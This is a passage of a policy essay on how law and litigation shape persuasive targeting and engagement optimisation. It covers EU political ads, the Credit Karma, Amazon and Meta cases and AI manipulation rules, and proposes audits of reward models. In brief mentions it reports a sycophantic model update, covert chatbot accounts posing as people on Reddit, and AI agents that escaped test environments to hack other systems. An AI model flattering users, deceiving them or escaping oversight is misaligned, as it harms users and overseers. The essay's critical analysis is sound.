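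The regulation leaves message testing largely unaffected. It exempts newsletters to members and subscribers as long as the sender doesn't use personal data to select who gets which message. Reyes could probably still send four drafts to random groups of subscribers and then send everyone the winner. If she picked a separate winner for past donors, as the Obama campaign did, she would lose the exemption.

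Advertisers must also tell viewers which groups they targeted, what kinds of data they used and whether AI was involved. Researchers and journalists can request the same information. These targeting disclosures don't include the results of message tests.

It's hard to say how well the consent rule works, because the two largest sellers of online political ads left the market rather than apply it.

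### Google and Meta stop selling political ads

Google ended political advertising in the EU on September 22, 2025, and Meta followed on October 6. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta blamed "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty.

This changed conduct, but not in the way the law intended. Hungary held a parliamentary election in April 2026, and its ruling party, Fidesz, had been the EU's biggest political advertiser on the two companies' platforms during the 2024 European elections. Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026) reports that Fidesz and its allies spent €9.2 million on those platforms in the first nine months of 2025, or 87% of all political ad spending there in Hungary. Most of the ads disappeared after the withdrawal.

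Some political ads kept running after Meta banned them. In Hungary, Liberties, a European civil liberties group, counted 183 from one pro-government organization after the ban, at a cost of at least €200,000. Before the ban, Fidesz and its allies had been spending about €1 million a month. In the Netherlands, researchers checked about 7,000 ads that ran on Facebook and Instagram in early 2026 and found more than 500 from parties or local candidates, according to Dutch News' *Meta's own ban on political advertising "is not working"*. These advertisers had made little effort to hide. Parties can identify themselves as such on their accounts, so Meta could have caught many of the ads just by checking who placed them.

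The public can now see less of the political advertising that remains. Google deleted seven years of European political ads from its archive, according to *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025) by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program. AlgoSoc also examined campaigns' own disclosures in the Dutch election of October 2025 and found that only 43 of 65 campaigns named the media they had used. The three largest campaigns that didn't had spent over €3.2 million in total. The European Commission plans a central European archive, but it was due no earlier than April 2026, six months after Meta's withdrawal.

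### How removed ads came back

The most detailed audit of the ban comes from Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement Gap*. They followed four anonymous Facebook pages that ran 662 ads aimed at a single Hungarian constituency with about 76,000 voters. One page, "Not Our War", showed realistic AI-made videos of soldiers dying. Meta removed few of its ads at first and most of them later:

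| Month (2026) | Ads launched | Ads removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 70 | 1 | 1% |
| February | 233 | 175 | 75% |
| March | 76 | 65 | 86% |

The videos kept appearing in people's feeds despite a high removal rate. Another page, "Dog Adventures", ran ads every day for 50 days. It promoted a small satirical party at the expense of the main opposition candidate. The party denied any connection to the page. When one of the page's ads ended, a new ad with the same video nearly always appeared by the next day, and at one point 17 copies of a single video were running.

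Running many copies pays off if Meta judges each one separately. If every copy has a probability *p* of removal on a given day, and the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of K copies survives is

1 − *p*^K.

If each copy of an ad has a 70% chance of being removed within a day, a single copy has a 30% chance of surviving the day, while ten copies judged independently have a 97% chance that at least one will. Meta's decisions weren't fully independent, because it often removed several copies together, but they were inconsistent enough that running many copies could keep an ad up. "Not Our War" launched ten identical ads on February 6. Meta removed five within four days as too violent and left the other five up until February 23.

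The operators then replaced the video's violent opening with an ultrasound scan. When Meta began removing the ads for being political, which editing the video could not prevent, they went back to the original version. They had started in January with a few ads that reached hardly anyone, which Voltsichina and colleagues interpret as a test phase. The operators tried variants, saw which ones stayed up and launched more, which resembles message testing with Meta's filter in place of an audience.

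Meta also failed to connect the pages. On February 28, it finished removing ads for another of the war videos. That same day, the video reappeared on a page created on February 27, where a single ad ran until March 24 and reached 76,831 accounts. That is about the size of the constituency's electorate, though some of the accounts probably belonged to people outside it. Matching identical videos across pages would have been more effective than removing single ads faster.

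Meta still responded to reports better than Google did. The Hungarian monitors reported 1,739 items to Meta, which removed 73% of them, or 61% when counting only ads. They reported 15 ads to Google, which removed none and didn't reply. The anonymous campaign apparently failed, since the opposition candidate it attacked won the seat.

### Who lost reach

The ban hurt different parties in different countries, depending on which had relied on ads. In Hungary, it hurt the governing party, Fidesz, which tried to make up for the loss with an online activist group called Fight Club that had about 60,000 members. Journalists also found some 2,000 fake Facebook pages and profiles promoting Fidesz politicians' posts. Political Capital concludes that the activists had only a modest effect and that paid ads had reached far more people. Opposition candidates had fewer followers than Fidesz candidates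 but got twice as many reactions.

In Germany, by contrast, the far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75% of the roughly €14 million that parties and other groups spent on online political ads in the three months before the 2025 federal election, according to Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026). The center-right CDU and center-left SPD each spent about five times as much as the AfD, and the Greens ten times. Who Targets Me, which campaigns for transparency in political advertising, argues that the ban probably helped shape the AfD's result in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026.

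The mainstream parties did lose more advertising, but this probably didn't reduce their vote by much. The best estimate from the 2020 ad-removal experiment in the United States was 14 net votes per $1,000 of Facebook advertising. At that rate, the CDU's spending of about €1.9 million would have gained it around 27,000 votes out of roughly 50 million. That could matter in a very close race but wouldn't explain a large swing.

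Small parties may have lost more than their budgets suggest. Denk, a Dutch party that mostly represents minorities, used Facebook to reach people interested in Arabic pop music, Turkish television dramas and couscous, according to Bloomberg's *Dutch Far Right Gets Unexpected Boost From AI, Political Ad Ban* (2025). These interests are stand-ins for ethnic origin, the kind of sensitive data the regulation is meant to protect, but Denk was using them to reach the people it represents.

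Local candidates have a similar problem, since most media also reach people who can't vote for them. AlgoSoc found that advertisers on Meta's platforms most often targeted ads by a single criterion, usually location. In the median election, ads with three or more criteria accounted for only about 7% of spending. In 2019, Google limited the targeting of election ads worldwide to age, gender and general location. A similar limit would therefore have stopped detailed profiling while still letting local candidates target by location. The evidence on small campaigns mostly concerns how they used ads before the ban, so it can't show how many votes they lost.

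### Posters, events and unpaid posts

AlgoSoc predicted that parties wouldn't campaign much more on the streets. For *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern*, Dachwitz (2026) asked campaign staff in three German states with elections in September 2026, and their answers suggest a larger shift. They said they had moved money into events, posters, regional media and better online content. One analyst said there were 40,000 more posters in Saxony-Anhalt than at the previous election, partly because new parties were running. Dachwitz did not ask the AfD, and campaign staff have reason to say they adapted well.

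The ban also made parties depend more on unpaid posts, which feed ranking spreads only if people respond to them. AlgoSoc expects this shift to reward polarizing content, and Political Capital found that Fidesz's network of allied pages typically used more divisive and exaggerated language. However, neither compared the tone of parties' posts before and after the ban. Posts can also attract engagement without being angry. *Parties turn to organic posts under social media ad ban* (Daily Baltic, 2026) describes a conservative politician in Estonia who attracts viewers with gardening and cooking videos.

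### Pauses and labels in the United States

In the United States, platforms have mostly restricted political ads for short periods. Facebook stopped running them after the November 2020 election, but Le Pochat and colleagues found that some advertisers got around the pause by not declaring their ads as political. A pause that relies on advertisers' declarations mainly restrains those who follow the rules. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta outlines political ad restrictions* that Meta again planned to limit campaign ads in the last week before the 2026 midterms.

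The United States had no federal rule on AI in political ads during those midterms. More than half of the states have passed laws on deceptive AI-made election content. These laws typically require a label or ban such content close to an election. In 2025, a federal judge struck down two of California's laws, one for violating freedom of speech and the other because federal law protects platforms from liability for what users post. Most of the AI-made ads in the Wesleyan Media Project's count had no label, so the state laws haven't made labels universal.

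Viewers can also scroll past an ad before its label appears. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Leal, 2026) describes an ad by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, that showed his opponent, James Talarico, rewriting the Book of Genesis. The ad used real quotations in an invented scene, and the notice about AI appeared only after 20 seconds.

Even a prominent label may not make a message less persuasive. In two of the chatbot experiments, an AI label lowered people's trust in a reply but not its influence. A general warning didn't make the chatbot less persuasive either, though a warning of partisan bias did. If ads work the same way, telling viewers which opponent paid for a video should make them more wary than telling them that software made it. But both experiments used chatbot text, and video could be different because people may treat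 a realistic scene as evidence that something happened.

### The free-speech objection

Critics say that rules like the EU's silence legitimate speech along with manipulation. An opinion article in Euronews (2025) points out that the regulation covers charities and think tanks as well as parties, and applies year-round to ads meant to influence legislation. A group wanting to advertise against a hospital closure could therefore lose access to Facebook ads years before the next election. The fine against X also risked reviving a dispute with Washington over free speech, according to PBS's *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025).

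The regulation's defenders can reply that it doesn't restrict what an ad may say. Its preamble states that it should not affect the content of political ads, and *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, an EU summary reposted by PubAffairs Bruxelles, says it doesn't cover personal opinions or editorial content. Candidates can still post whatever they like without paying. Meta and Google chose to leave when they could have offered ads without personal targeting. The Commission fined X for its archive, its checkmarks and its treatment of researchers, not for anything its users had said.

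The law still allows political ads, which is a good answer to the charge of censorship but a weaker one to the complaint about lost access, since that permission does little for a charity that can no longer buy an ad. Who Targets Me, which supports transparency rules, argues that the EU should have required only disclosure and the verification of advertisers, and that the platforms would then probably have stayed. Meta's own statement gives this some support, because in it the company objects to limits on targeting and notes that it had offered an archive and identity checks since 2018. But Meta profits from targeting, so it would be expected to object to those limits, and no European country has tried the narrower rules since the withdrawal.

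## Which legal cases and company checks changed conduct

Ad archives leave out the messages that lost a test and the reasons for choosing the winner. A government can demand those records in a lawsuit. American authorities have used the internal tests and research of Credit Karma, Amazon and Meta against them, with mixed effects on the companies' later conduct.

### Credit Karma's winning phrase

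Credit Karma shows people their credit scores and recommends credit cards. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, took action against the company over its use of the phrase "pre-approved". According to the FTC (2022), Credit Karma told many users from February 2018 to April 2021 that they were "pre-approved" for a card. Its A/B tests had shown that people were more likely to click on these offers than on offers promising "excellent" odds. For many offers, lenders refused almost a third of applicants. Applying could also lower a person's credit score, because the lender made a formal check.

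The agency used the tests as evidence that Credit Karma knew the phrase gave people false certainty. The company's training materials for customer service staff also listed complaints from people turned down for a "pre-approved" card as a common problem. The higher click rate alone can't prove the agency's claim, since people may click on a word they like without misunderstanding it. Together with the training materials, though, it shows that the company knew the phrase both drew more clicks and misled people.

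Credit Karma had to pay $3 million to consumers who had wasted time on applications, and to stop making such claims. It must also keep records of its A/B tests, surveys, focus groups, eye-tracking studies and other user research. The FTC later finalized the order by a 4–0 vote. The order makes it easier to investigate the company again, but keeping test results is a much smaller duty than showing them to someone before launch. The conduct in the complaint had ended 17 months before the FTC announced the case, so the order may have changed little besides the record-keeping.

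### Amazon and the clearer sign-up page

Amazon's case shows more of what happens inside a company when an honest message loses a test. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that Amazon's checkout pages led many shoppers to join Prime, its paid subscription, without realizing it. One button offered "FREE Two-Day Shipping" but also started a trial that turned into a monthly charge. Amazon's designers and researchers repeatedly asked for clearer pages:

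| Year | What staff proposed or tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | They tested clearer buttons and prices on a small share of American shoppers | Subscriptions fell, and the Prime division ended the project |
| 2019 | They took the problem to an executive above both divisions | He vetoed any change that would reduce sign-ups |
| 2020 | Amazon introduced a clearer page in September | Subscriptions fell, and executives went back to the old design |

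Amazon judged the Prime division largely by subscription numbers, and the design researchers partly by how many customer "frustrations" they eliminated. Each group argued for the page that suited its own metric. Prime staff recognized in a 2020 memo that a clearer page was bound to look like a loss, because every test used the existing, confusing page as its baseline.

Suppose 1,000 shoppers see each of two sign-up pages, one confusing and one clear. The confusing page gets 100 sign-ups, 20 of them by mistake, and the clear page gets 82, one of them by mistake. The clear page gets 18% fewer sign-ups in total but slightly more intended ones, 81 compared with 80. Amazon could have estimated the number of intended sign-ups, since its researchers already studied complaints and calls from people who had joined by accident.

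Amazon settled in September 2025, eight days after a federal judge ruled that it had broken the law by taking shoppers' billing details before telling them all the terms. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2025) required Amazon to pay a $1 billion penalty and set aside $1.5 billion for refunds. For ten years, Amazon must state the price and the automatic renewal on the sign-up page, mention Prime membership on the button, and give people a clear way to decline and a simple way to cancel. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

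The FTC estimated that 35 million people had joined unintentionally or had trouble canceling. According to the FTC, Amazon had refunded over $845 million by September 2026. Payments will continue until April 2027. A revised order raised the maximum refund from $51 to $200 per person. AARP's *Millions of Customers Will Soon Receive up to $200* (2026) explains that people who got $51 in the first round will receive another $149 if total payments are still too low by February 2027.

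It is less clear whether the settlement changed the pages. Amazon told the Epoch Times, in a report carried by California Insider, that the required process largely matched the one it had used for several years. B99.9's *Amazon to pay $2.5 Billion to settle FTC case* likewise reports that the settlement required no additional changes. But the September 2023 complaint described a phone page that still hid the renewal terms below the sign-up button, which the order forbids. If Amazon's pages already complied by September 2025, the company must have fixed that page after the complaint.

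The investigation probably changed Amazon's conduct more than the final order did. The complaint attributes some changes in 2021 to regulatory pressure, and the FTC says Amazon made others just before the first complaint in 2023. The best evidence would be figures on accidental sign-ups before and after these changes, but nobody has published them.

Lina Khan, who headed the agency when it sued, called the $2.5 billion a "drop in the bucket". Amazon earned more than $12 billion from subscriptions in the second quarter of 2025, so the sum equals about 19 days of that revenue. But the refunds return some of the money that the confusing page brought in, so an executive comparing two pages now has to consider possible refunds as well as lost subscriptions.

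The order requires Amazon to save every version of its sign-up and cancellation screens, along with complaints and refund requests, but unlike Credit Karma's order, it doesn't mention test results. The FTC can still demand documents, but if Amazon has no duty to keep its tests, the agency may never learn that a clearer page has again lost in testing.

### Meta's internal research in court

New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta went further than the consumer cases, because the state argued that designing for engagement was itself harmful. The state's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) draws heavily on the company's own files:

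- A presentation from May 2020 linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent.
- Tests in June 2019 found that Instagram recommended more minors' accounts to users who already followed minors. Teenagers made up 26% of the people it recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sexual purposes.
- In October 2020, an employee wrote that the feature suggesting people to connect with was responsible for 80% of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors.
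- A presentation from August 2022 put the share of teenage weekly users of Instagram who showed signs of problematic use at 18.3%.

In the first of the case's two phases, a jury decided in March 2026 whether Meta had misled the public about these risks. It had to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who would not have used the platforms if they had been properly informed. The jury found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total.

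In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were also a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a whole community, such as polluted groundwater. He wrote that "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that damage teenagers' health and safety. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund, $420 million of it for treatment. The state had proposed a 15-year program, but he chose a shorter one because 15 years would have meant paying for harm that hadn't happened yet.

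The internal files are better evidence of what Meta knew than of how much harm it caused. On harm, the court relied on doctors, teachers, health statistics and expert witnesses, and had to decide only whether Meta was a substantial cause. Depression among New Mexico's teenagers rose fairly steadily from 2009 to 2023, with a sharper increase during the pandemic, but that trend doesn't show how much was due to Instagram rather than poverty, violence or other apps. The judge accepted that other causes contributed and that teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Instagram, but he gave weight to educators' testimony that Instagram caused the most trouble in their schools.

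### Why the judge left the feed alone

The New Mexico order requires Meta to change its platforms as well as pay money. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) lists a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, mandatory warnings and restrictions on AI chatbots. Meta must hide "like" counts on minors' accounts unless a parent decides otherwise, stop recommending children's accounts to adults, and block messages to minors from adults they aren't connected to. It must also try to build, within two years, a model that predicts which users are under 13, and report on its progress twice a year, according to WNYC's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*.

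These duties apply only in New Mexico, and Huamani and Schuettler report that Meta has no deadline for introducing them and plans to appeal. The time limit is also a generous three hours a day, which would stop the heaviest use but not change how the feed chooses what a teenager sees within that time.

The judge left that choice in place. *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* (rawveg, 2026) quotes the order as granting "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". Meta can also keep infinite scroll and videos that play automatically. KANW reports that the judge repeatedly cited the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. He also reasoned that restricting Meta's features while its competitors kept theirs would harm the company.

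Earlier in the same judgment, the First Judicial District Court rejected Meta's Section 230 defense, holding that the state was suing over Meta's design, not over other people's posts. So Meta can owe money for the effects of its ranking and still keep the ranking. A Tech Policy Press commentary argues that similar orders elsewhere would change the incentives of Meta's managers. That could happen if a company expects harm to cost more than engagement earns, but the company would still choose which metric to optimize.

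Chatbot companies may have less protection under Section 230, because it covers content that somebody else provides, while a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model. Companies could still raise the free-speech objection, however, and a judge could still be reluctant to redesign software.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

Meta had got into trouble much earlier, when it was still called Facebook, over a test whose results it had published itself. For one week in January 2012, the company altered the feeds of 689,003 users. Some saw fewer posts containing positive words and others saw fewer containing negative words, while comparison groups had posts left out at random. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word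 per thousand in their own posts.

The effect was tiny, but the public reaction was strong because users hadn't known they were in an experiment on their emotions. The Common Rule, the main set of US rules on research with human subjects, requires informed consent in most cases and review by an ethics board. It applies to research that federal agencies conduct or pay for, and Facebook was a private company using its own money. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its board didn't need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment and collected the data. The journal that published the paper later added a statement of concern about consent and the lack of a way to opt out.

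Some researchers defended the experiment by pointing out that Facebook was already ranking everyone's feed, and that without a test neither the company nor its users would find out how the ranking affected people's moods. That is a good argument for running the test, but it doesn't explain why Facebook couldn't have asked for volunteers.

In October 2014, Facebook announced that a panel of its own researchers, engineers, lawyers and policy staff would give extra review to studies of particular groups or of deeply personal subjects such as emotions. Later practice improved in at least one respect, since the people in the feed experiments during the 2020 election had agreed to take part. But the panel belongs to the company whose research it judges, and outsiders can't see which studies it rejects. Ordinary product tests also continue without an ethics board, and no American law required one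 when OpenAI tested the sycophantic version of GPT-4o on some of its users.

### Undisclosed chatbots on Reddit

In the best-known recent case, a University of Zurich team used language models to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The experiment ran between late 2024 and early 2025, and the forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. The accounts posed as people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counselor. In one version of the experiment, the team used a second model to estimate each user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts and tailor the reply to them.

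The team told the moderators afterwards, and the moderators told the forum in April 2025. A draft paper claimed that the comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. Those figures are hard to interpret because the accounts could invent personal experiences that an honest human writer couldn't claim.

Unlike Facebook, the researchers had an ethics committee. It had advised them to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the committee said it would review such projects more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish.

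The experiment was already over by then. Formal review had allowed it, and publicity stopped only the publication of the results. The researchers also could have studied the question without using an unsuspecting forum. In 2026, a team tested eight weeks of covert hints about basic income on participants it had recruited, using a chatbot it had built for them.

### Rules aimed at manipulation by AI

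The European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. An AI system may not use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behavior and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also may not exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

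The ban covers systems that distort behavior, even if that wasn't the objective. This matters for chatbots trained on approval, since their developers may not intend any particular influence. The chatbot that learned to encourage simulated gamblers could plausibly break the rule if it did the same with real ones. One that effusively praises a novelist's first chapter almost certainly wouldn't, because an authority would struggle to show significant harm.

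A separate part of the act covers general-purpose models. Their developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. For the most advanced models, the code lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks that companies must always assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. Harmful manipulation here means persuasion or deception aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Companies must test for this risk, decide in advance how much of it they would accept, and report to the Commission.

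The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as The Next Web reported that month. In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. The investigations concern AI agents that got out of test environments and hacked other systems, so they won't settle how the rules apply to persuasion.

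California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for conversations about suicide. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Lawmakers removed a provision in an early draft that would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals and other features that encourage heavy use. That provision came closest to regulating engagement as a target. Operators don't have to file their first annual reports until July 2027, so there is little official evidence yet on what the law has changed.

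The FTC has relied on its general powers over unfair and deceptive practices. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies with companion chatbots, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm. In 2026, it sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. These are demands for information, not findings that either company broke the law. But the case against Credit Karma depended on internal documents, and a chatbot company's files might include a test in which users preferred a less accurate model.

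### Persuasion in developers' own safety rules

Some developers have written rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four main risks. When the company tested GPT-4o in 2024, the model's written arguments reached the lower end of "medium" risk, a rating that did not prevent release.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks on April 15, 2025. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Those measures can work against customers who break the rules, but they do less about a model that influences people because of how OpenAI trained it. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o began reaching users nine days after the change.

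The older framework probably wouldn't have stopped the April update either, because it measured how well a model could change minds, and the problem with the update was that the model agreed with people too readily. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over such behavior.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the dangerous abilities it monitors in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behavior systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. A chatbot that shifts 1% of a district's voters might decide an election and still fall far below this threshold.

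The difference between the two companies is smaller in Europe. OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice, so it has to assess the risk of harmful manipulation there even though it no longer tracks that risk under its own framework. The code has one advantage over a voluntary framework, which a company can rewrite whenever it likes.

### What an auditor would need to see

Most of these tools act on something other than the training metric. The Amazon order governs a web page, California's law governs what a chatbot tells its users, and the developers' frameworks measure what a finished model can do. The AI Act comes closest to the metric. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods and what they designed the model to optimize for, and to give the Commission this documentation on request. The Commission can also request access to the model, including its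 source code.

A general description wouldn't be enough. "We train for helpfulness" could describe both the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew and the one that replaced it. An auditor would need more specific records:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Every part of the reward and its weight | How much users' approval counts compared with accuracy |
| The reward model itself | Whether it prefers flattery or invented evidence |
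| Test results for rejected versions | Whether a more accurate version lost because fewer users came back |
| Notes from the decision to launch | Which warnings the company had and what outweighed them |

The second record is especially useful because an auditor can experiment with it. For example, the auditor could write 1,000 pairs of equally accurate answers, one flattering and one plain, and score them with the reward model. If flattery has no effect on the scores, the flattering answer should score higher in about 500 pairs, and chance would rarely push that count above 531. A count of 620 would show that training pushes toward flattery, whether or not the company intended it.

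This test doesn't require access to private conversations, so it avoids one common objection to audits. Companies also object that rewards are trade secrets, but an auditor can work under a duty of confidentiality, as financial auditors do. Rewards that depend on who is asking are a harder problem. To catch a model that flatters only the 2% of users who reward it, the auditor would have to repeat the test with many kinds of user profile.

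The lawsuits may also discourage companies from testing for harm. Credit Karma's tests and Meta's research became evidence because the companies had run them and kept the results. A cautious lawyer might now advise a developer not to measure whether flattery brings users back. A rule that only requires companies to keep records adds to the incentive not to test, because a company that never runs the test has no records to keep. Regulators could remove that incentive by requiring every developer to take a few measurements, such as how often each candidate model gives users false answers and how many users regret following its advice a month later. A similar rule could require companies to count accidental subscribers as well as total subscribers in every test of a sign-up page.
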